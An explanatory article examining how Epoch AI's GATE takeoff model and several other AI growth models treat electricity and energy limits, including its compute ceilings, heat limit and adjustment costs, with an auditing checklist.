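# How economic takeoff models such as Epoch's GATE represent energy

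## How takeoff models link compute, automation and growth

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from doing some of an economy's work to doing all of it, and of how output changes along the way. These models usually assume that AI systems become more capable as developers devote more computation to them, and that developers can buy more computation. The rest of the model comes from growth economics. The human workforce grows slowly, but once machines can do a job, the supply of labour for that job can grow as fast as investors build machines.

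GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is one of the most detailed attempts to link compute, automation and growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, released it in March 2025. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an integrated assessment model, a type used in climate economics that joins an engineering model of a process to a model of the whole economy. The core of GATE is a feedback loop in which investment buys computing capacity. Part of that capacity trains AI systems to do more tasks, and the rest runs the trained systems as a workforce. Output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more computing.

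### From dollars to compute

GATE counts computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Erdil and colleagues use as a benchmark, performs about 10^15 of them a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, and costs $30,000 to $40,000. A dollar of hardware therefore bought about 10^18 operations a year in 2025. This figure is the model's hardware efficiency, H, which does not measure how much electricity the hardware uses.

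New hardware adds to the stock of physical compute each year, while 30% of the existing stock fails or becomes obsolete. Effective compute, measured in effective FLOP (eFLOP), is physical compute multiplied by a software-efficiency factor, which is set to 1 at the start of 2025 and rises as algorithms improve. Research spending raises both hardware and software efficiency, with diminishing returns and an eventual ceiling on each. The default ceiling for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level. Better algorithms improve the output of every chip already in place, whereas better chip designs help only the chips that people buy afterwards.

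The model includes steep adjustment costs, meant to reflect how hard it is to expand chip factories and their suppliers quickly. With the formula's default values, increasing the existing stock by half in one year costs 3.75 times the list price of the added hardware, and doubling it costs ten times the list price.

### From compute to tasks and digital workers

GATE ranks all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest to automate, without specifying where real jobs fall in the ranking. About 10% of tasks count as automated at the start. That share stays constant until training compute passes roughly 10^30.5 eFLOP. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 eFLOP.

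Epoch AI lists the training requirement for full automation among the parameters that matter most to the results. Erdil and colleagues took it from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of "biological anchors", which estimated the computation needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The default requirement is about sixty billion times the size of the largest training run in the model's starting year, which is 5 × 10^25 eFLOP.

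Inference, the computation spent on running a trained system, can substitute for some training compute. A system that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can manage tasks that would otherwise require a bigger training run. Under the default settings, a hundredfold increase in inference substitutes for a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of 100,000 times more inference. With this substitution, training compute of about 10^34 eFLOP makes every task feasible, though running the system then takes a lot of compute. Software progress alone cannot supply the rest of the increase in training compute. Even if software progress reaches its 10,000-fold ceiling, the defaults imply at least 20,000 times the physical operations of the largest training run at the start of 2025. Those operations use electricity whether or not a model includes its cost.

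In GATE, inference compute also provides digital workers. The number of workers on a task is the inference compute devoted to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. That amount ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, a figure based on early character-recognition software, to 10^24 for the hardest, somewhat above an estimate for the human brain. On these figures, before any improvement in software, one H100 replaces about 30 million people at the easiest task, while one digital worker at the hardest task requires more than 30 H100s. Workers need more inference compute if their task requires more training compute than developers have used so far. If it requires ten times as much, each digital worker needs 100 times the usual inference compute.

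Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch published, accepts most of this framework but objects to the idea that labour accumulates. In Golub's view, algorithms and specialised equipment accumulate, while the "workers" are temporary instances that operators switch on and off. This distinction matters for energy because a worker that exists only while a chip is running depends on a continuing supply of power as well as the past purchase of the chip.

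### From tasks to output, and back to investment

Output depends on effective labour and ordinary capital:

output = A × (effective labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

A is a productivity constant. The model also has room for a fixed factor, F, such as land or natural resources, but its default weight is zero. Effective labour combines the human and digital workers on every task:

effective labour = (∫ (workers on task i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

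The substitution parameter ρ sets how much an abundance of one task can make up for a shortage of another. In GATE, ρ must be negative, which makes tasks complements. For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooks but only one waiter can still serve only a few meals. Economists call the resulting limit on output a Baumol effect. The default value of −0.65 is a midpoint between published estimates for whole economies.

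Under this formula, if digital workers become unlimited in 30% of tasks and people stay in their old jobs, effective labour rises by 73% and then stops. If the displaced people move to the other 70% of tasks, as the model assumes by default, it rises to about two and a half times its original level. If 90% of tasks are automated and nobody moves, it rises 35-fold. Once AI can do every task, no human-only tasks hold back the rest, and effective labour can grow as fast as compute. Golub considers the constant ρ a significant limitation, because the way people and AI complement each other will probably change as AI improves, and several of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changes.

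In GATE, an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research, and splits compute between training and inference. The planner tries to maximize total well-being from consumption over time, discounting the future at 5% a year and valuing an extra dollar less as people get richer. By default, the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will unfold. The model is too complicated to solve by hand, so a computer starts with a guess at the whole path of decisions and adjusts it step by step until no further change improves the result.

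Economists often use a planner as a shortcut for working out what a competitive market would do. Golub points out that the shortcut fails here because firms doing AI research neither capture all the benefits they create nor bear all the harms. Erdil and colleagues note that their version produces no prices, wages or interest rates.

### What the model produces

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that in GATE's default runs, the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output, and world growth reaches 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call this growth result "far too aggressive to be plausible". Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks.

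The investment figure is large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and a planner who is certain that AI will eventually do all their work gains by spending heavily now to bring that date forward. The formula above helps explain the growth figure. Unlimited digital labour in 30% of tasks, with people free to move to other tasks, raises output by about 80% even if the capital stock stays the same. An economy that made this gain in three or four years would grow by 16% to 22% annually, and investment in ordinary capital would add to that.

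Epoch built three optional add-ons to temper the model's results. An "R&D wedge" reduces the return that the planner expects from research, because real firms capture only part of the benefit. Investor uncertainty replaces the planner's perfect foresight with a set of beliefs about how far automation can go, which the planner revises as evidence arrives. The third add-on stops people from moving out of automated tasks, an extreme assumption that makes the remaining human tasks as tight a bottleneck as possible. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, with a wedge of 10 and a 50% chance that automation would stall at 30% of tasks. World growth still reached 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive near full automation. The wedge alone barely changed initial investment, but adding uncertainty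 reduced it from 24% of world output to around 15%.

That remains far above actual spending. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts worldwide spending on data centres in 2026 at almost $1 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including regulation, taxes, uncertainty about robotics and human caution, but not electricity. They say they cannot identify the main one.

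Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its forecasts, and warns that the model is likely to predict poorly close to full automation and after it. In its March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, Epoch likewise asks readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of dynamics. The announcement also gave the default AI investment as nearly $20 trillion, which differs from the figure in another Epoch write-up. Some critics think the model is too aggressive, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed it for Epoch, found its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than his own median expectation. His main complaint is that GATE in effect ignores superhuman performance, whether in speed or in quality. Neither side's criticism undermines the basic mechanism, in which the large gains from full automation bring investment forward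 and growth picks up well before the last task is automated. Whether the physical world, including the electricity supply, could absorb that investment on the model's schedule is a separate question.

### Power, energy and how a model can include them

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy, measured in watts. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts (30 billion watts) of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Energy is power multiplied by time, so drawing 30 gigawatts continuously for a year would use about 263 terawatt-hours (263 trillion watt-hours). Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes around 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the system.

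Chip energy efficiency, the number of operations a chip performs per joule, connects these quantities to computing. A joule is one watt for one second, so dividing operations per second by operations per joule gives watts. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at 10^12 operations per joule draws 1,000 watts. Energy efficiency is different from H, because halving the price of a chip doubles H without changing how much power the chip draws.

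A takeoff model can make electricity an explicit input with its own quantity and price. The modeller can then set a limit, such as a rule that all running chips together may not use more power than is available that year. A simpler option is to include electricity in the cost of compute. Each dollar then buys somewhat fewer operations than the chip price alone would suggest, and more expensive power makes compute more expensive, but power can never run short. The model can also leave electricity out, in which case hardware costs nothing to run. GATE mostly takes this last approach. Its budget covers consumption, hardware, the two kinds of research and ordinary capital, but not electricity, although energy does underlie two of its distant technical limits. Erdil and colleagues name energy requirements and electricity provision as constraints that future versions should model explicitly, and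 expect that doing so could substantially change the timing of AI deployment.

The choice matters because a planner with $25 trillion to spend can absorb a cost and carry out the same plan somewhat more expensively, but can't exceed a ceiling. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They found that doubling the price of electricity would reduce that value by $441 million, which would not stop the owner from building. A one-year delay in starting up would reduce it by $543 million, so they concluded that firms should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year sooner. They call their estimates tentative, and the two losses are not far apart, but the comparison suggests that developers worry more about when they can get power than about its price. *Why American data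 centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to get it to them.

A single firm can often avoid such a delay by paying for its own generators or outbidding a rival for a grid connection. The industry as a whole is less able to do this, because until new power plants and transmission lines are finished, higher bids mostly move electricity from one user to another. Chips beyond the available supply sit idle, whatever they cost. Over enough years, construction can expand the supply, and power becomes a cost again rather than a fixed limit. GATE's default run puts a quarter of world output into AI in its first year, which leaves very little time for building.

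## Where energy appears in GATE's equations and parameters

GATE has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and none is a quantity of electricity or its price. Energy still affects two of the model's technical ceilings, and two other, more general features could represent a power shortage. Finding all four requires reading the derivations in the technical paper's appendix as well as the equations, because energy units cancel out before the values enter the model.

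### The budget

The natural starting point is the budget constraint, equation 24 in the technical paper, which covers everything the social planner can buy with a year's output:

consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ output

It has no term for the cost of running the hardware. The only restriction on use is a companion constraint, which limits training and inference together to the stock of effective compute. After the planner buys a chip, the chip therefore runs at full capacity at no further cost until it fails or becomes obsolete. The solver cannot leave chips idle, because the shares of compute for training and inference always add up to 100%.

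GATE's productivity constant A arguably accounts for electricity costs implicitly, because it reflects world output, which statisticians calculate after subtracting intermediate goods such as the power a factory buys. That is reasonable for the economy of 2025, but it works less well when the stock of chips grows many thousandfold, because A stays the same while AI's power bill rises. Power stations are part of the model's $450 trillion of ordinary capital. But the equation for the stock of compute does not include ordinary capital, so the planner can multiply the number of chips without adding generators.

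### The starting price of compute

The modellers derived the starting value of H from the H100 chip's speed and a purchase price of $40,000, which is the only cost included.

Elsewhere in the technical paper, the modellers acknowledge that large installations also require spending on cooling, power delivery, fast connections between chips, electricity, maintenance and specialised staff. H includes none of these costs. The modellers consider strain on the chip supply chain more important for their purposes, and they represent it through GATE's adjustment costs. A user could allow for the omitted costs by choosing a lower H, since the model accepts any value from 10^17 to 10^19. However, that would treat electricity as part of the chip's purchase price, when the owner actually pays for it only while the chip runs.

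Omitting electricity costs makes little difference at first. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the H100's energy efficiency as around 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which implies a draw of about 700 watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip continuously for a year would cost about $630, or roughly 2% of its price. That share can change because the price and energy efficiency of chips improve at different rates.

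### Four places to look

The table lists the parts of GATE where energy enters or could enter.

| Part of the model | Default | Permitted range | Basis for the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum hardware efficiency, H max | 10^23 operations per year per dollar | 10^21 to 10^25 | Ideal chips, with electricity at $0.01 per kilowatt-hour |
| Physical compute limit, C_L | 2 × 10^38 operations per year | 8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41 | Ideal chips, using 1% of the Earth's energy budget |
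| Weight of the fixed factor, F | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | A choice to leave F out |
| Compute adjustment costs | Exponent 4, timescale 2 years | 3 to 5, and 1 to 4 years | Judgement, and construction times for chip factories |

### How efficient chips could become

The two ceilings, H max and C_L, are based on the same estimate by Ho and two colleagues. Almost all current processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) technology. To estimate the most operations per joule that a CMOS processor could ever perform, the researchers added up the least energy that each operation needs.

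Part of that energy goes into switching transistors. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is known as Landauer's limit, and reliable switching probably needs ten to a hundred times more. Ho and colleagues allowed for 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. Most of the rest goes into moving data. Sending a signal means charging and discharging the wires on a chip, so the energy depends on the number of wires, their length and the square of the voltage.

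They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges for these quantities. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. This figure is for 4-bit operations, or arithmetic on numbers stored in four binary digits. If the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of digits, the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency in the same format. They chose four bits because they wanted an optimistic upper bound and because others had already proposed ways to train neural networks at that precision.

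The estimate covers only irreversible chips, which lose most of the energy stored in a transistor as heat whenever it discharges. Reversible chips could in principle recover much of that energy, but Ho and colleagues left them out because they would require substantial hardware redesign. GATE's two ceilings therefore apply to today's type of chip, and a different technology could exceed them.

### The ceiling on hardware efficiency

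The modellers turned this physical limit into an economic one in two steps:

5 × 10^15 operations per joule × 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar ≈ 10^24 operations per dollar

10^24 operations per dollar ÷ 10 years = 10^23 operations per year per dollar

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so 3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar is an electricity price of one cent per kilowatt-hour. The modellers assume the price could fall to this level from about ten cents today. They divide by ten to spread the dollar over the ten years they expect a processor to remain in use.

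H max is in effect what a dollar would buy if chips were free and their owner paid for ten years of electricity in advance. Electricity is therefore the only cost of computing at this ceiling, whereas the annual budget treats it as free. The modellers took the procedure from Tom Davidson, who published an earlier takeoff model in 2023, and they warn that other bottlenecks might stop progress before chips reach these limits.

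The ceiling affects the model well before hardware reaches it. GATE multiplies the growth rate that research would otherwise produce by this fraction:

(log H max − log H) ÷ (log H max − log starting H)

The fraction is 1 at the start and 0 at the ceiling. By default, the ceiling is 10^5 times the starting level, so each tenfold improvement in hardware lowers the fraction by 0.2. Because the fraction always starts at 1, changing H max doesn't affect the initial growth rate of 27.5% a year, and its later effect is gradual. If electricity stayed at ten cents, H max would be about 10^22. After a hundredfold improvement in hardware, research would then deliver 50% of its unconstrained growth rate, compared with 60% under the default.

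The one-cent electricity price is built into H max, so it stays fixed throughout the simulation, however much power AI demands. Users cannot change this price separately from chip efficiency, because the model contains only their combined result.

GATE is also inconsistent in how it measures H, since the starting value counts 16-bit operations and the ceiling counts 4-bit ones. The appendix gives the 16-bit limit too, at about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule, but GATE uses the 4-bit figure. Using 16 bits throughout would have put the ceiling near 10^22, leaving room for a 10,000-fold improvement instead of a 100,000-fold one. The mismatch is partly justified, because switching to less precise arithmetic does get more operations out of a chip. But a 4-bit operation does less work than a 16-bit one, and GATE counts both equally towards the training requirement for full automation.

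The ten-year lifetime also conflicts with the 30% annual depreciation rate, which implies that a chip lasts little more than three years on average. A three-year lifetime would roughly triple the ceiling. The permitted range covers all of these changes, although 16-bit arithmetic combined with today's electricity price gives about 10^21, the lowest value allowed.

### The heat limit

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the Earth can shed only so much heat without warming. To set the limit C_L, the modellers assumed that computing could use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates each year. They estimated that energy at 5 × 10^24 joules by treating the Earth as a perfect radiator at 300 kelvin (27°C). Their listed inputs give about 7 × 10^24, but the difference hardly matters for such a rough limit. Multiplying 1% of their estimate by the efficiency limit for chips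 gives roughly 2 × 10^38 operations a year. The technical paper puts that efficiency limit at 4 × 10^15 operations per joule in the footnote containing this calculation and at 5 × 10^15 in the appendix. Both figures probably come from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 4.7 × 10^15.

The modellers put humanity's present energy use at 5 × 10^20 joules a year, so the default limit allows AI a hundred times that amount. That limit equals 1.6 million gigawatts of continuous power, over 50,000 times the capacity of the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

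GATE applies the limit gradually. If Q is the stock of physical compute, then

usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q/C_L)

The economy loses about 1% of its compute when Q is 1% of C_L, and half when Q equals C_L. Usable compute never exceeds C_L, however large Q becomes.

The default heat limit has almost no effect on when full automation arrives, judging from simple arithmetic with this formula rather than a run of the model. By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 effective operations of training. If software never improved and the economy had enough chips to do all of this training in one year, the heat limit would reduce the economy's compute by less than 2%. If software efficiency had reached its 10,000-fold ceiling, far fewer chips could do the same training in a year, and the reduction would be about two parts in a million.

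The lowest permitted value is 8.6 × 10^34 operations a year. The modellers calculated it by multiplying a pessimistic figure for the efficiency of ideal chips, 1.6 × 10^14 operations per joule, by the world's present energy use. Even the strictest setting therefore allows AI as much energy as the whole world now uses. It also assumes chips more than a hundred times as efficient as the H100, though part of that gain comes from comparing 4-bit operations with 16-bit ones. In 2023, Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation of how large a training run could be if it used all the world's primary energy for a year. Their answer, for 16-bit operations, was around 10^35, and GATE's default limit is 2,000 times higher.

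The strictest setting could still matter if software stopped improving, because meeting the full default training requirement would then take nearly 37 years, even if the economy used every available chip for training. If software reaches its ceiling, the constraint is again negligible.

A deeper problem is that C_L limits operations, which correspond to a fixed amount of heat only if chip efficiency is fixed. The modellers assumed ideal chips from the first year onwards. Performing 2 × 10^38 operations a year on H100s would release about 1.4 × 10^26 joules, nearly 30 times the modellers' figure for all the energy the Earth gives off. Even at the lowest setting, H100s would need about 120 times the world's current energy use. A real heat limit would allow fewer operations while chips were inefficient and more as they improved. GATE cannot reproduce this because it has no variable for the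 energy efficiency of the chips in use.

For the same reason, lowering C_L is a poor way to represent a shortage of electricity. The parameter has one value for the whole simulation, but the power supply grows as people build more of it. The permitted values are also far too high. The 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 could support at most about 1.3 × 10^30 operations a year on H100s, ignoring cooling and other overheads. The lowest setting for C_L is about 65,000 times that.

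### The fixed factor

If the user switches on the fixed factor, the production function becomes:

output = A × (effective labour)^(0.65 − μ) × (capital)^0.35 × F^μ

Here μ is the weight of F. The *GATE* announcement lists natural resources among the inputs to production, but they have no effect until the user raises μ above zero. With μ at 0.1, doubling both effective labour and capital increases output by 87% instead of 100%. With μ at its maximum of 0.3, the increase is 62%. The starting amount of F doesn't matter because the model adjusts A to match actual world output in the first year.

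F could be a rough substitute for an energy constraint, but it differs from electricity in ways that matter during the transition to full automation. F is fixed, whereas people can increase the electricity supply by building power stations. Scarce F lowers output across the whole economy but leaves every chip running at full capacity, so it slows AI development only by leaving the planner less to invest. In this type of formula, more labour and capital can always raise output, even if F is very scarce. F is better suited to questions about the distant future, such as whether a finite planet eventually limits growth.

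### Adjustment costs

Adjustment costs are the feature of GATE that most resembles a shortage of power, because they make rapid expansion expensive. The formula is easier to read as a markup on the list price of new hardware:

total cost ÷ list price = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) ÷ (χax)

Here x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is a timescale and χ is an exponent that makes the markup steeper. With the defaults, a = 2 and χ = 4, replacing the 30% of compute that wears out each year costs 2.3 times the list price, and tripling the stock in one year costs 39 times the list price.

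Epoch AI's documentation misstates adjustment costs in a way that could mislead anyone changing these settings. In its example, an investor spends as much in one year as the existing stock is worth, with a timescale of one year and quadratic costs. The documentation says adjustment costs take about 70% of the money, but under the formula they take about 27%, and the other 73% becomes new capital. With the default settings for compute, the loss is 63%.

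The evidence behind the defaults concerns chip manufacturing. The two-year timescale comes from VerWey (2021), a study of 635 chip-factory projects between 1990 and 2020. On average, these took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. The modellers chose the exponent by judgement, setting it higher than the 2 they used for ordinary capital because chipmakers depend on specialised lithography machines, packaging and chemicals. They used no data on power stations, transformers or grid connections.

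If anything, GATE makes power stations easy to build. It counts them as ordinary capital, and the planner can double the entire stock of ordinary capital in a year for 1.5 times its list price, whereas doubling the stock of compute in a year costs ten times its list price.

A user could set a higher timescale to allow for slow grid connections. At the four-year maximum, doubling the stock of compute in one year costs 39 times the list price instead of ten. This would delay the build-out, but not quite in the way a power shortage would. The markup depends on growth in operations, so it raises the cost of replacing old chips with new ones that do more work on the same power. It also applies only to purchases, and chips already in place remain free to run.

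Most importantly, the planner can always expand faster by paying more, which would be impossible under a firm limit on power. A steep enough markup can have the same effect as a firm limit for one particular investment path, but not if the planner has more money or a stronger reason to expand quickly.

### What the modellers and reviewers said

The technical paper states near the beginning that GATE incorporates energy limitations, but its conclusion lists electricity provision as future work and says that the model's adjustment costs do not fully capture it. The two statements are compatible if "energy limitations" means the physical limits behind H max and C_L. The model's growth and automation dates do not allow for a shortage of power, although someone who read only the opening could easily assume that they do.

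The GATE paper also mentions energy when it explains why the model holds A, general productivity, constant. Letting AI raise A could produce growth so explosive that the model would be hard to solve with its current method. The paper says such a version would probably need additional limits on energy availability, heat and raw materials.

Neither of the two published reviews mentioned electricity. In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub praised GATE for taking physical limits and bottlenecks seriously, "very much unlike many discussions by technology leaders". Golub also called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer rationale for the formulas, especially the one for ordinary capital. Golub came closest to mentioning electricity when objecting to accumulating labour, listing software, specialised equipment "and some others" as the inputs that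 activate digital workers. Electricity would be an obvious candidate for those others.

Greenblatt's concerns, in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, were mostly the opposite. Greenblatt asked how GATE handles diminishing returns to software research near its limits, and whether advanced AI could build chip factories faster or even bypass the existing supply chain with nanotechnology. If so, GATE's adjustment costs would be too high, and electricity would become a more likely bottleneck because chips would no longer be the slow part. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, so the fact that it doesn't mention electricity is weak evidence that leaving it out of GATE is harmless.

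### Updates since 2025

Epoch does not appear to have added electricity to GATE since its release. In December 2026, the model's documentation still had the same default values for H max, C_L, F and adjustment costs, and no electricity parameter. It still described a sensitivity analysis, to show which parameters influence the results most, as a future project. The parameters Epoch considers most important are the training requirement for full automation, the point at which extra compute starts to automate more tasks, and the returns to hardware and software research. None of the four energy-related features is among them, which fits with how far away the two ceilings are under the default settings.

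When Epoch AI reviewed its work in 2025, it named calibrating GATE with real-world data and refining the model's equations as the next steps. Epoch already collects some of the data that an electricity module would need. Its energy-use page reports two trends that GATE does not use: the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, and the power required to train frontier models has been doubling annually.

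The solver can return unreliable answers for some combinations of parameters, so anyone who adds electricity to the model will also have to check the solver's results. When a result looks odd, Epoch AI recommends changing the settings slightly to see whether it persists.

### A checklist for auditing a takeoff model

The same checks work for other models that link computing to growth:

1. Read the budget constraint and look for a cost of running hardware as well as buying it. If there isn't one, ask whether the model can ever leave a chip idle.
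2. Work out which costs the starting price of compute includes. The price of a chip leaves out the building, the cooling, the grid connection and the electricity.
3. Search the derivations for joules, watts and electricity prices, even if the equations contain none. Note whether each figure can change during a simulation.
4. Convert every limit on computing into watts, using the efficiency of current chips, and compare it with the power that AI uses today.
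5. Check that starting values and limits use the same numerical precision and the same hardware lifetime.
6. For any general friction or fixed input, find out what data the modellers used to set it, whether it restricts computing or the whole economy, and whether enough money can always overcome it.
7. Change each energy-related parameter across its full range and rerun the model. If the date of full automation barely moves, the model's forecast does not depend on energy in any practical sense, whatever its description says.

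## How other takeoff and growth models treat energy

Like GATE, four of its closest counterparts lack an electricity input with its own quantity and price. They differ in how they set the amount of available computing, which determines how one could add energy to them.

In some models, spending buys compute, so a power limit would add a new constraint on how much compute the money buys. In others, the modeller sets compute growth as an input. A careful forecast of that growth may already account for slow grid connections or scarce generators, in which case adding a power limit would count the same shortage twice.

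### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents the Full Takeoff Model, which is GATE's closest relative. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median result is about three years. The central equation is:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

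Research spending drives the first two terms. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, for example, produces about five doublings of operations per dollar. The third term is closer to an outside assumption. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and world spending on AI computing starts to double about every three years. Davidson guessed this rate from the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Faster economic growth raises spending further, but the largest training run can never cost more than about 1% of world output, a cap that GATE's planner doesn't have.

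The equation has no term for power. Davidson's summary of the framework's limitations mentions data and various delays, but not energy. The ceiling on hardware efficiency does depend on electricity, if it works like the version GATE's modellers took from Davidson. To represent a power shortage, a modeller would have to slow the growth of spending on chips or add a limit on how many chips can run. The second change would matter more, because Davidson found that the compute needed to run AI systems rarely holds back automation in the model.

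Power demand would grow fairly slowly at first in Davidson's assumed build-out. Spending and operations per dollar each initially double about every three years, so the amount of computing bought worldwide each year grows by about 59% annually. Epoch AI reports that chip energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, so power demand would grow by about 13% a year until AI began to speed up research and the economy. This is a rough calculation, not a run of the model.

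The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a severe power shortage would delay full automation. In a simple version of Davidson's model, without any feedback from AI, full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Developers get a tenfold increase by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. The remaining thousandfold increase takes about eight years, at 0.4 powers of ten a year. If AI's power supply stopped growing, physical compute could grow only as fast as chips became more efficient, about 0.15 powers of ten a year. Software would add about 0.13, so the thousandfold increase would take about 11 years.

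In this simple version, a complete freeze therefore causes a delay of only three years. The full model would probably be more sensitive to a freeze, because in that model automation raises output, and higher output pays for more chips.

The Full Takeoff Model also includes some tasks that only machines and equipment can do, not people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without more equipment would raise output about sixfold. Power stations could count as part of that equipment. But as in GATE, a shortage of ordinary capital would limit output without leaving any chips idle.

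### Korinek and Suh's growth scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computation each requires, much as GATE does, but they do not model how the economy produces compute. An "automation index" marks the most complex task machines can do, and it grows at a fixed rate the modeller chooses. Machines can therefore do every task after 20 years in one AGI scenario and after five in the other, regardless of how much the economy invests.

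Investment still determines output, because households must save to build the capital that does the automated work. After full automation, growth settles at

The growth rate is (output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) ÷ risk aversion, which gives (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18% a year.

Korinek and Suh count power plants as capital, along with compute, robots and factories. Their basic model treats all capital as uniform, so savings can become either chips or generators as needed, and power shortages never delay the use of chips. They suggest modeling capital adjustment costs as a useful next step.

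One of their extensions comes closer to modeling a real power shortage by making capital specific to the task for which firms built it. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, the compute for those tasks starts at zero, and people keep doing the work until firms have built enough. Returns on compute start very high and fall to normal as the stock catches up. Grid connections and generators would fit this description well, but the extension sets no minimum construction time, so the shortage lasts only as long as it takes to save enough to build the compute.

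Energy also appears in an extension that adds a fixed factor, M, for "minerals or matter". Korinek and Suh suggest that matter or energy may be the ultimate source of scarcity in the long run. Their examples of fixed factors include solar radiation, so sunlight would count as fixed even though a solar farm is capital. In their illustration, M has a weight of 0.10 and growth eventually stops.

If M equals 1 and the paper's other values stay the same, the formula for the final state implies that output levels off at roughly 10,000 times its starting level. Korinek and Suh do not report this figure, and it depends on how one scales M. Still, it suggests that M, like GATE's F, matters more for the distant future than for the transition.

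### Restrepo's economy of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes compute the scarce factor in the whole economy. People and computers can both do any kind of work, and each kind has a price in computation:

work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work)

Total compute, Q, is the number of operations that the world's chips and data centres can perform per unit of time. Restrepo assumes that Q grows without bound and does not model who pays for it. The main result is that once computers do all the work that growth depends on, output grows at the same rate as Q. If AI also does the science, the growth rate becomes

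growth of output = growth of Q × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, for example, slowing the growth of compute from 20% to 10% a year lowers the growth of output from 40% to 20%. A power shortage would enter as slower growth in Q, and the economy would feel it in full.

Restrepo comes close to including energy in two places. The first lists "producing energy" as an example of bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing. The second covers physical jobs, for which Restrepo sometimes reinterprets Q as "a bundle of energy and computational resources". This keeps the mathematics simple, but a single quantity cannot represent an economy with plenty of chips and too little power to run them.

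Q also leaves out chip efficiency, which heavily affects how much power the transition would need. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and the human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Matching eight billion brains at the lower figure would take about 57,000 gigawatts with H100s, more than three times humanity's present energy use. It would take about 17 gigawatts with chips at the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, though that limit is for less precise arithmetic. Both power figures are calculated from Restrepo's inputs and are not results from the chapter.

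Restrepo justifies assuming abundant compute by estimating that capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Even with chips at the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, that would take the power of more than 500 billion suns. GATE's default heat limit caps compute at about 6 × 10^30 operations a second. Restrepo's results don't depend on reaching 10^54, because they require only that compute (Q) become large enough, but sustained growth does require that compute have no nearby ceiling.

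Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this problem in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo. They point out that the results hold only if AI can replace energy, materials and space as well as labour. They also argue that taking compute as given hides some of the most important dynamics of the transition, and they urge modellers to represent how compute is produced. Among their evidence is a slowdown in microprocessors, whose performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Those figures predate the AI boom and cover general-purpose processors. Specialised chips have kept improving for longer, although Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits.

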